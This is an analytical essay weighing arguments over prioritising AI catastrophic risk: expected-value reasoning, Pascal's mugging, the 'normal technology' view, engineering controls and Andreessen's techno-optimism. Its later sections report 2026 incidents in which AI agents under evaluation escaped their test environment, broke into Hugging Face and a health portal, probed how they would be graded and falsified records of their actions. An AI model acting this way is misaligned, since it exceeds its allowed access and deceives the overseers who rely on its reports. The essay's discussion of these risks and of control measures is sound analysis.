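A government can have good reason to fund something that isn't the best use of its money. Kosonen's philosophy thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), compares what a donor could do with $10,000. Spending it on malaria nets saves about 2.5 lives. For AI safety, she uses estimates from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction at 0.1% or more over the next hundred years, and think $1 billion would reduce that chance by at least a hundredth of its value. At the low end of both estimates, $10,000 reduces the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion.

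With 8 billion people alive, that saves 0.8 lives in expectation, so the nets do more good. If the risk were 5% and $1 billion still removed a hundredth of it, the same $10,000 would save 40 lives. The two causes do equal good at a risk of about 0.3%. That is close to the superforecasters' median for extinction, so donors who care only about people alive now could reasonably disagree about which to fund.

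### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who would have come later. If 11 billion people at a time live for 80 years each, and humanity lasts another million years, about 140 trillion people will live in that time. A donation that cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 billion then saves 14,000 lives in expectation, more than the same donation would save if spent on malaria nets. Bostrom has used similar reasoning to argue that even a very small reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion people alive today.

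Ord also cares about the size of the future, but he does not rely on tiny probabilities. Kosonen cites Ord's estimates of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a hundred years, and a one in ten chance from AI alone.

Many people reject the premise because they think a person's death is terrible but see no comparable loss when a possible person is never born. For them, the 140 trillion add little or nothing. Shulman and Thornley object instead that the argument would justify too much. It would support almost any sacrifice by people now alive to pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous research, or to build sealed underground colonies that could restart civilisation. Voters would not accept this, so Shulman and Thornley advise campaigners to rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis when they talk to governments.

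### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom himself wrote the best-known story about what can go wrong when people multiply tiny probabilities by vast stakes. Russell (2022) retells it in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*. A man in a dark alley asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life. Pascal is almost certain that the man is lying. But if he gives the promise even one chance in a quadrillion, handing over the wallet gains him 1,000 happy days in expectation, which is a bargain. If Pascal thinks the chance is smaller, the mugger can make up for it by promising more days.

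In another version, which Kosonen takes from the philosopher Dylan Balfour, a stranger in a pub warns Pascal of a secret plot to release a deadly disease. The stranger says the brewery that makes his favourite ale is also working on a vaccine but can't pay its electricity bill, so Pascal can save humanity by buying him a pint.

An appeal for AI safety funding can sound uncomfortably like the mugger's offer, but the mugger has no evidence and can raise the prize whenever his victim hesitates. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% does not depend on how many people might live in the future, and they had no reason to inflate it to get anyone's money. The comparison is fairer to someone who concedes that AI catastrophe is vanishingly unlikely but says the stakes make up for it.

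### Fanaticism

Fanaticism, as philosophers call the view behind the mugging, is the claim that however small a probability is, and however good the safe alternative, some prize is big enough to make the gamble better. Wilkinson (2020) accepts this view in *In defense of fanaticism*. His main example is a choice between two ways to spend $2,000. One is certain to save a person from malaria, and the other funds research that has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, which Wilkinson admits conflicts with his own intuition.

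He thinks that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it, and one of his arguments uses a series of small steps. Saving 10 billion lives with a probability of 0.999999 seems better than saving one life for certain. Multiplying the probability by 0.999999 again seems worth it if the number of lives grows enormously. After about 21 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a billion, even though each step seemed like an improvement. Anyone who rejects the final gamble must therefore reject some step, and say that saving more lives, however many, could not make up for reducing the chance of success by one part in a million.

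Wilkinson concedes that some people will happily refuse. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas argue that any theory that ranks options consistently will sometimes recommend choices that are either too timid or reckless. It will either reject a small risk for an unlimited gain or accept near-certain disaster for a tiny chance of such a gain.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

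The philosopher Bradley Monton defends timidity in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. Those who keep accepting gambles like the mugger's will very probably end up poor, because nobody lives long enough for the rare win to make up for the losses. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral choices, so their gambles can average out across the world even if one person's do not. This reply is less convincing for AI safety, because all the donors are betting on the same event.

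Monton's view needs a threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Monton's own is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, a little below the chance of a fair coin landing tails fifty times in a row. An AI risk of 0.1% is above all three thresholds.

It also matters which events the threshold applies to. A 0.1% chance of extinction over a century is about 1 in 880 million for any given hour. Someone who considered each hour separately and ignored every probability below 1 in 10,000 would ignore the whole risk. Kosonen discusses a better rule, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes. But Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule of this kind either brings back fanaticism or leads to circular preferences, where someone prefers A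 to B, B to C and C to A.

Kosonen concludes that ignoring tiny probabilities does not defeat the case for protecting the far future. The risk is too large to ignore, and the case for AI safety does not depend on trillions of descendants. If $10,000 cuts the risk by 1 in 10 billion, spending it this way does more good than spending it on malaria nets, as long as the expected number of future people is above 25 billion. With 11 billion people alive at a time, humanity would need to survive only about 182 years beyond the next century to reach that number, even without space colonies.

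A sceptic would do better to focus on the donor's chance of making a difference. At one in 10 billion, that chance is far below both Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, even if catastrophe is quite likely. But suppose 100,000 people could each give $10,000. Together they would raise $1 billion and cut the risk by 1 in 100,000, which may be well worth the money. If each of them dismisses their own contribution as negligible, nobody gives. Kokotajlo (2018) similarly argues in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that it is hard to find a rule for ignoring existential risk that doesn't also imply people shouldn't vote or wear a seatbelt. He does not think this justifies every sacrifice, and calls it naive to put preventing extinction first at odds of one in a quadrillion.

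### When other dangers remain

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad accepts expected value reasoning and the importance of future people but doubts that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. He argues that people who think the world is very dangerous should expect humanity to have a short future, so saving it from one danger does less good.

In his simplest model, every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected number of centuries that humanity survives is (1 − *r*)/*r*, which is 4 if the risk is 20% and 999 if it is 0.1%. If people removed this century's risk completely but left later risks unchanged, the numerator would become 1 and the expected number would rise to 1/*r*. The gain is exactly one century, whatever the value of *r*. With 11 billion people living for 80 years each, a century contains about 14 billion lives, which is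 a large number but far smaller than 140 trillion.

Cutting this century's risk by a fixed amount is worth less when later centuries are more dangerous. A reduction of one percentage point adds five centuries to the expected future if the risk in every later century is 0.2%, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20%.

Defenders of the long-term argument can answer that the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% in each of the next two centuries and 0.1% per century from then on. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries instead, the same reduction is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity will probably not survive that long.

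Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so far so soon. He questions whether growing wisdom or wealth will make humanity safe, since future technology may be more destructive than ours. But he leaves aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, for example by helping a single authority manage every other risk. This is a serious omission for the argument about AI, because many people who fear superintelligence also think a safe one could do this. The solution would be uncomfortable, because anyone who controlled such a system would have enormous power.

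The modest argument is largely unaffected, because most people alive today have decades left to lose, and those decades are valuable even if civilisation would have ended a few centuries later.

### One in a billion, one in a thousand, one in twenty

The table shows what the modest argument implies for 340 million people if a programme removes the risk entirely, at $10 million a life.

| Chance that everyone dies | Expected deaths | Value of removing the risk, per person |
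|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.34 | 1 cent |
| One in a thousand | 340,000 | $10,000 |
| One in twenty | 17 million | $500,000 |

If the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion, the whole country should pay $3.4 million to remove it, enough to fund a few researchers for a few years. Only counting future generations could make the risk a priority, and the objections to prioritising it on those grounds are strongest when the chance is this small. Buffon and Condorcet would ignore the risk, but Monton would not, because his threshold for ignoring risks is lower. If 140 trillion people are still to come, removing the risk saves 140,000 lives in expectation. On Thorstad's simple model, with a 20% risk in every century, it saves about 70.

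A one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe is too large to dismiss as a Pascalian gamble, and the modest argument supports substantial spending if the spending works. Thorstad's argument can reduce the expected benefit to future people, but it doesn't change the 340,000 expected deaths among people alive today. The critic's best reply is that a programme might remove only a small part of the risk, and that malaria nets might save more people for the same money.

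If the risk is one in twenty, a programme that removed only a fiftieth of it would save 340,000 lives. The $500,000 figure should not be taken literally, because most people don't have that much and the $10 million figure comes from choices about much smaller risks. Still, someone can think a 5% chance of everyone dying deserves priority without caring about the far future or accepting fanaticism. A critic would have to dispute the 5%, show that prevention doesn't work, or show that it causes more deaths than it prevents, perhaps by delaying useful technology.

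### Risks that money cannot reduce

Tractability is the extent to which effort reduces a problem. If the chance of catastrophe were 50% and no available spending could change it, money would do more good buying malaria nets than funding prevention. The size of a risk limits how much prevention could be worth, but it does not determine how much a billion dollars would reduce that risk.

The estimates in this debate make very different assumptions about that. The table converts them into American lives, without discounting.

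| Whose assumption | Risk removed by $1 billion | Lives saved in expectation | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, baseline, first billion | 1 in 8.3 million | 41 | $24 million |
| Shulman and Thornley, all measures | 1 in 400,000 | 454 | $2.2 million |
| Greaves and MacAskill, AI safety | 1 in 100,000 | 3,400 | $290,000 |

Spending is more than 80 times as effective under the most hopeful assumption as under the least hopeful one. At $10 million a life, AI safety fails the test on Jones's baseline and passes easily on Greaves and MacAskill's figures, even though those figures start from a lower risk. None of these assumptions is based on measurements of how much past spending reduced the chance of catastrophe, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure that.

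Safety research can be worth funding even if we don't know whether it will work. Suppose that a $10 billion research programme has a one in ten chance of cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and otherwise achieves nothing. In expectation, it saves 34,000 American lives, at about $290,000 each. But safety work can also increase the risk. Thorstad notes that some of the people most worried about existential risk oppose research into deflecting asteroids, because the same technology could direct one towards Earth. If the $10 billion programme also had a one in ten chance of raising the risk by 0.1 percentage points, its expected benefit would be zero.

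## The view that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the measures people propose against superintelligence would make the world more dangerous. The essay is still the most developed case against prioritising the risk from superintelligence. They compare AI with electricity and the internet and accept that its capabilities will probably keep growing, but they think people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs.

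### From methods to adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI progress into methods, applications and adoption. Methods are techniques, such as the large language model. Applications are the products that companies build with them, and adoption happens when people and organisations change how they work to use those products. A laboratory can improve its methods in months, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades. They think AI does most of its good and harm at that stage.

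"AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly showed up in the productivity statistics, because factory owners who simply switched to it gained little. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around the production line, and hired, trained and managed workers differently.

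Adoption is slowest where mistakes can cause serious harm. The American software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which had looked accurate in the company's own tests. But one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. In real hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to move slowly.

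Even outside such fields, many people can use a product without using it much. One survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. This implies that an hour of work with AI produced about a quarter more than an hour without it. If AI use rose to 20% of working hours with the same gain per hour, productivity would rise by 5%, or about half a percentage point a year over a decade, which would be noticeable but not explosive growth.

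### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capabilities from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. So they argue that the fair comparison is between AI and people using AI. The Ezra Klein Show's October 2026 interview with Narayanan, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), takes its title from this distinction.

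On this account, a loss of control happens in two steps. A capable system gains power, then uses it against people. Those who fear superintelligence expect that we will fail to prevent the first step, so they rely on alignment to prevent the second. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on preventing the first, by limiting the power that AI systems have.

They also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Fast calculation helps in chess, but chance plays a large part in elections, and they think good forecasters are already close to the limit. Alexander replied that there is no particular reason to expect evolution to have made humans as good at forecasting as anything could be. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) answered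 that they had always meant trained teams with good tools, which may include AI, rather than the unaided brain.

That answer makes the prediction easier to defend but less reassuring. If a team keeps up with the best AI only by copying the AI's forecasts, people have not kept control in any useful sense. Safety depends on whether the team can tell when the AI is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess a human partner can do little better than defer to the machine.

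### Control without alignment

Most of the safeguards that the Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends come from ordinary engineering and do not require an AI system to have good goals. A company that uses an AI agent to pay its invoices, for example, can deny it access to the payroll, stop it automatically if it attempts an unusually large payment, log everything it does, and hold each transfer for a day so that a clerk can cancel it. A simpler and more reliable AI system can check the agent's work. The essay also recommends regular audits, and mathematical proofs that critical software does what its designers specified.

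Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a human to approve every action an AI takes. They think the human would soon approve everything without looking, or the company would lose business to a less careful rival. But competition could weaken the other safeguards too. Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026) argue in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* that competition is already pushing AI into use faster than people can control it.

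Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets, with help from regulators, to punish carelessness. Their example is driverless cars, where the cautious Waymo became the leader, while Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its driverless unit. Their counterexample is social media, where companies competed to build more compelling feeds and neglected the effects, partly because it is hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm. AI agents may resemble social media in this respect. If an agent breaks into a stranger's computer, the victim is not the company's customer and may never learn who did it.

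Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI with dangerous goals would fail long before anyone gave it much power. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly, the owner would send it for repair the same day. This argument works for systems that misbehave whenever they get the chance, but a system might behave well in tests and badly later. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but they call it an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. Hubinger and other alignment researchers doubt that detection will keep up. Much of the disagreement about priority is about whether it will, and historical evidence about factories and electric motors has no bearing on that question.

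### Policy for two possible futures

Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the dangers they discuss. They call a risk speculative when further evidence could resolve the uncertainty about it, though such a risk can still be large. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. The risk of a nuclear war in the next ten years is different, because no measurement made today could resolve it. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment is like the asteroid, because the case for it rests on assumptions that research could confirm or refute. This explains why they want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in itself, by funding research on how people misuse AI and requiring companies to report on its use and failures.

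They recommend resilience against the dangers that remain. Someone who asks a model for a persuasive email may be a marketer or a fraudster, and the model often lacks the information to distinguish them. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training don't depend on that distinction, and they also protect people from fraudsters who don't use AI. Buterin argues for defensive technologies on similar grounds.

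The alternative is nonproliferation, Narayanan and Kapoor's term for limiting who can have powerful AI, for example by requiring licences or banning open-weight models. They argue that such measures do harm if AI proves to be a normal technology. If thousands of products depend on a few companies' models, one flaw exposes them all, as when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer outsiders can study the models, a few companies gain more power, and defenders lose tools that determined attackers can build for themselves.

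| Policy | If AI proves normal | If superintelligence is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict powerful AI to a few developers | Concentrates power and weakens defenders | Gives governments fewer developers to watch |
| Spread powerful AI widely | Strengthens defenders and competition | Makes an uncontrollable system harder to contain |
| Incident reports, early warnings, protection for whistleblowers | Helps | Helps |

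Narayanan and Kapoor accept everything in the table, including the danger in the middle row. They still favour spreading AI cautiously, and they want governments to be ready to change course.

However, one of the two possible mistakes is harder to undo than the other. A bad licensing law can do damage for decades, but a later government can repeal it. People who lose control of a superintelligence may not get a second chance. Restrictions could therefore be justified even if superintelligence is unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such probability estimates, and they also doubt that restrictions would prevent a loss of control.

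### "Extraordinary" intervention

They developed that doubt in May 2026, in reply to the American journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asked whether AI was a normal technology. He agreed with them about its slow effect on jobs but not about its dangers. He argued that AI's new abilities surprise even its developers, and that this could justify extraordinary rules to stop companies selling products that are too dangerous.

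In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor give three signs that a measure is extraordinary: it acts on harms that have not yet happened, it restricts people other than those who would do the harm, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. These signs are matters of degree. Narayanan and Kapoor regard American controls on chip exports as modest, and think that testing models before release could be useful in giving defenders time to prepare.

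They argue that stricter measures would cost a great deal and achieve little. Governments have been able to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, at enormous expense, because the weapons need enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and they estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best. To delay the spread of AI by longer than that, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then online access to capable models, and perhaps what research people may publish. A single breakthrough that made training cheaper could still make these restrictions ineffective.

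The history they cite only partly supports their conclusion. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. This is a good example of a government restricting something it should have left alone, but the government also gave up those powers, which counts against their warning that controls on AI would become permanent. A few months' delay may also be valuable if hospitals and power companies use it to repair their systems.

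Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why governments have neglected resilience. Building it requires legislators, many agencies and thousands of organisations to work together, whereas a president acting alone can put pressure on a handful of companies. They conclude that the United States needs to get better at ordinary policymaking. That is good advice, but if the country can't follow it, rejecting restrictions in favour of resilience could leave it without either.

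### Whether history is a guide

Critics say that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their historical comparison without showing that it fits. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens finds significant flaws in their essay. The LessWrong version says the essay leaps from the claim that AI's effects will arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies, though the first could be true without the second. The same critic thinks some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may still be right, because a country facing an abnormal technology must not slow its own defences.

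Narayanan and Kapoor openly assume that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies unless specific evidence shows otherwise. That is a reasonable starting point, but the choice of earlier technology matters. Less than seven years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938 and the destruction of Hiroshima. One government built and used the bomb without having to wait for businesses to reorganise or people to change their habits. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nuclear power, which spread slowly, is the better comparison for accidents with civilian AI. They leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission in an argument about catastrophe.

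The word "normal" has itself drawn objections from opposite directions. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, objects that a world in which machines did most human work would be highly abnormal. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk in a series critical of AI in education, rejects the label altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title if it had made clear that they were offering an alternative to talk of superintelligence.

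### Agents that do not wait

Slow adoption protects people only against dangers that depend on adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in the May essay that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. The same is true of an AI agent that acts outside its instructions. A hospital may spend ten years deciding whether to use AI agents, and one could still get into its computers during that time.

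Companies can also remove some barriers to adoption very quickly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that for almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor present this as evidence that habits change slowly. But they add that use rose dramatically with GPT-5, which switched between models automatically, so users no longer had to learn to choose one.

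### AI that improves AI

In the same guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI researchers were nowhere near recursive self-improvement. They also argued that such self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. A model that redesigned itself would still need permission to prescribe drugs, and would still have to wait for the results of a clinical trial. In a footnote, they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved self-improvement.

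AI now does a growing share of AI research, and according to METR it may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said that the normal-technology framework was correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement broke with the past. He took that possibility seriously but was not very worried about it. The qualification matters because self-improvement is what worries many people who prioritise the risk from superintelligence.

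Better AI may also weaken the outside limits. Narayanan and Kapoor say that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so AI has to learn it slowly, one workplace at a time. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) replies that companies can pay people to record themselves doing a job, then train the next model on the recordings. This would speed up the automation of office work much more than it would speed up drug trials, which take as long as the drugs take to act.

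### Adoption and productivity in 2026

The economic half of the thesis has held up well so far. In May 2026 Thompson observed that American GDP growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. In November Vinsel told a meeting of historians that people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026). Driverless cars also fit the pattern. Waymo's cars now crash far less often than human drivers, but the industry took more than two decades to reach that point.

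One cause of the delay is that AI systems can be capable without being reliable. Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others that proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind accuracy. If an agent gets each step of a task right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a twenty-step task without a mistake only 36% of the time. A business might use such an agent to write first drafts but not to prepare its tax return.

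These figures are weaker evidence against superintelligence than they look, because many people who expect it also expected an ordinary economy in 2026. Suppose the chance of average growth and low unemployment this year was 95% on the normal view and 80% on the rival view. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two should now put the normal view at about 54%. Steady growth in a year when AI systems could do most office work would be much stronger evidence for the normal view.

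The evidence on AI's capabilities fits the thesis less well, at least in computer security. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, admit that they underestimated how fast AI could improve in that field. They had paid too little attention to what they call jaggedness, AI's tendency to be far better at some tasks than at others. Because of it, an AI system can be dangerous in one field years before it is useful in most.

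### The agent incidents of 2026

The incidents of 2026 tested the other half of the thesis, about control. In July, OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of AI agents when they escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kapoor and Narayanan write that hundreds of agents took part, trying to find out how the evaluation would grade them. Platformer reported that the agents had falsified records of what they had done. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* points out that the models lacked the safeguards the company puts on its products, and that the main one was a research prototype the company did not intend to release.

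The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* discusses two cases that emerged later: one in May involving the software repository RubyGems, and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. According to Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, an OpenAI agent entered the portal, which belonged to the public insurer Medicare, on 18 June. OpenAI told the government 84 days later, in an email to a public inbox. The government has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's health records.

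Korman sees an ordinary security failure. He argues that people who fear extinction define superintelligence as something that can get past any security measure, and then conclude that only alignment can save anyone. He thinks these people are themselves a danger, because companies that believe them will neglect security. Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979, told Lehmann (2026) in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* that the idea that AI will rise up and wipe out humanity is "complete and absolute nonsense", and he wanted attention on obvious near-term risks. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, blames reckless experiments with a fairly common technology.

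Korman is right that defining a machine as uncontrollable does not show that anyone can build one. But he is wrong to suggest that people worried about AI care only about alignment. METR's reviewers, for instance, criticised Anthropic's monitoring, which is a security measure.

Many AI safety researchers take the incidents as an early sign of loss of control, and expect worse as agents learn to hide their reasoning. The two readings are compatible, since poor security explains how the agents got out and misalignment explains why they tried, which an ordinary machine would not do. Still, these agents are a long way from causing a catastrophe. Alexander's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as these did, and a truly rogue one that has left its developer's servers and is working to evade human control.

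Kapoor and Narayanan take a position in between. They agree that the incidents are mainly a matter of security and that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they do not think the problem of controlling more capable agents is solved. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want more investment in control methods, usable tools and company procedures. They also admit two further mistakes. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they had largely overlooked dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model. The second mistake is serious because the guide's case for not worrying much about the speed of development was that risks come with deployment.

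They think the incidents support their view in one respect, because the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from able to do serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, and the public reacted fiercely. If that pattern holds, societies will get warnings and can respond to them. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, gives the precedent of a graduate student's program that spread within a day in 1988 to some 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet. The response included setting up a permanent computer emergency team.

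But people noticed that program because it crashed machines, whereas Australia learned of an intruder in its own portal only after 84 days. Incidents that nobody detected are also missing from the record. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. If companies now adopt the controls that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, and outside investigators find fewer escapes even as agents become more capable, the normal-technology view will have passed a hard test. A fall in the number of incidents that companies themselves report would be much weaker evidence.

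## The techno-optimist and accelerationist case against safety concern

Narayanan and Kapoor object to some of the measures proposed in the name of AI safety, while the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen objects to the concern itself. He helped write Mosaic, the first popular web browser, and co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an investment firm that backs many AI companies.

*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) argued that public discussion of AI had become a moral panic. Andreessen said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). Four months later, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) extended the argument to technology in general. In it, he claimed that "existential risk" was one of the names used for a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation.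 Fortune (2023) called the manifesto a political-economic tract in defence of infinite growth and libertarian capitalism.

Together, the two texts make an argument with five premises:

1. Technology is the only lasting source of economic growth, and everything good depends on growth.
2. Free markets steer technology well and spread its benefits widely.
3. AI has no wants of its own, so it will not decide to harm people.
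4. Calls for safety rules serve companies that want protection from competitors, or come from people who make their living from alarm.
5. Precaution has itself killed people, above all by holding back nuclear power.

Andreessen concludes that companies should build AI as fast as they can. He adds that slowing AI causes deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". Only the third of the five premises is about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The others are about what societies lose, and who gains, when they try to prevent one.

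### Growth and markets

Andreessen names three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so only technology can keep growth going. Most economists would accept something close to this, but not his claim that people have raised their standard of living 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. Dividing today's American income per head by 10,000 gives less than $10 a year, which nobody could survive on. Economic historians' estimates for the world since 1800 are nearer to a ten- or twentyfold rise, which is still enough for his premise.

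The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, in notes on Andreessen's essay, complains that anything looks good if you list its successes and leave out its failures. Technology can make people on the whole richer even if some technologies do great damage. The chemicals that cooled refrigerators for much of the twentieth century thinned the ozone layer. Manufacturers invented substitutes, as Andreessen would expect, but largely because governments had agreed in 1987 to phase out the old chemicals.

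To support the second premise, Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators capture only about 2% of the value their technology creates. The other 98% goes to everyone else, so Andreessen calls innovation philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1. He also relies on Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners can never know as much as millions of buyers and sellers.

Both points are about trades between willing buyers and sellers, who can refuse a bad deal, but bystanders can't refuse the harm a trade does to them. Suppose a product earns its maker $2 million and is worth $98 million to its customers, but does $300 million of damage to other people. The maker and customers split the gains in the proportion Nordhaus found, yet the world is $200 million worse off.

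Lawsuits can make companies pay for such damage, but no company can lose more than it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of doing $100 trillion of harm, the expected loss is $1 trillion for the world but only $10 billion for the company. Its shareholders may reasonably favour the gamble. Andreessen says that the market disciplines sellers because they must change when buyers stay away. That works for bad products but not for extinction, which would leave no buyers.

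### "AI doesn't want"

Andreessen calls the fear that AI will decide to kill people a category error because it treats a machine like a living thing. He argues that evolution prepared animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and will no more come alive than a toaster will.

This argument resembles Pinker's about goals and has a similar gap. A chess program is not alive and feels no desire to win, but it still chooses moves that help it win. Safety depends on whether a system chooses actions that bring about some result, and AI agents do. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply on the blog of Point Nine, another venture firm, objects that Andreessen says almost nothing else about the danger itself and focuses on the psychology of the people who fear it.

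Jacobs also points out that Andreessen is inconsistent. Early in the essay, Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor with infinite patience and compassion, but when he discusses danger, he describes AI as only code. Jacobs himself sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he thinks Andreessen has not given a reason to dismiss the risk.

Andreessen also calls the fear unscientific, and asks what would falsify it and how anyone would know that danger was near. These were fair questions in 2023, and researchers have since proposed some answers, such as tests of whether a model can copy itself and avoid being shut down. His own claim that AI is by its nature under human control is also testable, and a single exception is enough to refute it. There was one in 2026, when people did not, for a time, control the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

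### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen explains who wants AI regulation with a theory about Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely believed that drink was destroying society, and bootleggers liked it because they made fortunes selling illegal alcohol. In his view, the Baptists of the AI debate are people who sincerely believe AI is dangerous, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation shut out start-ups and open-source competitors.

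Andreessen thinks the bootleggers win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's response to the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but those banks are now much larger. Economists call this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The example is weaker than he suggests, because a bank can become larger and safer at the same time, and regulators made the biggest banks hold more capital after the crisis.

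But regulatory capture does happen, and AI companies could profit from it. Suppose the law requires a safety audit that costs $10 million. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of it on the audit, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend all of it. Legislators can exempt small companies, but then a small company with a dangerous model escapes the audit, and companies have a reason to lobby over the size threshold.

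Some people who worry about AI concede that their side has neglected the danger of regulatory capture. In a comment on the LessWrong post *AI regulation is unsafe*, Richard Ngo, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, wrote that supporters of regulation against existential risk had not thought much about how capture might make that risk worse. He also rejected the common reply that even terrible regulation is worth trying because the alternative is doom. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) goes further, arguing that fear of superintelligence is already making AI less transparent and putting it in fewer hands.

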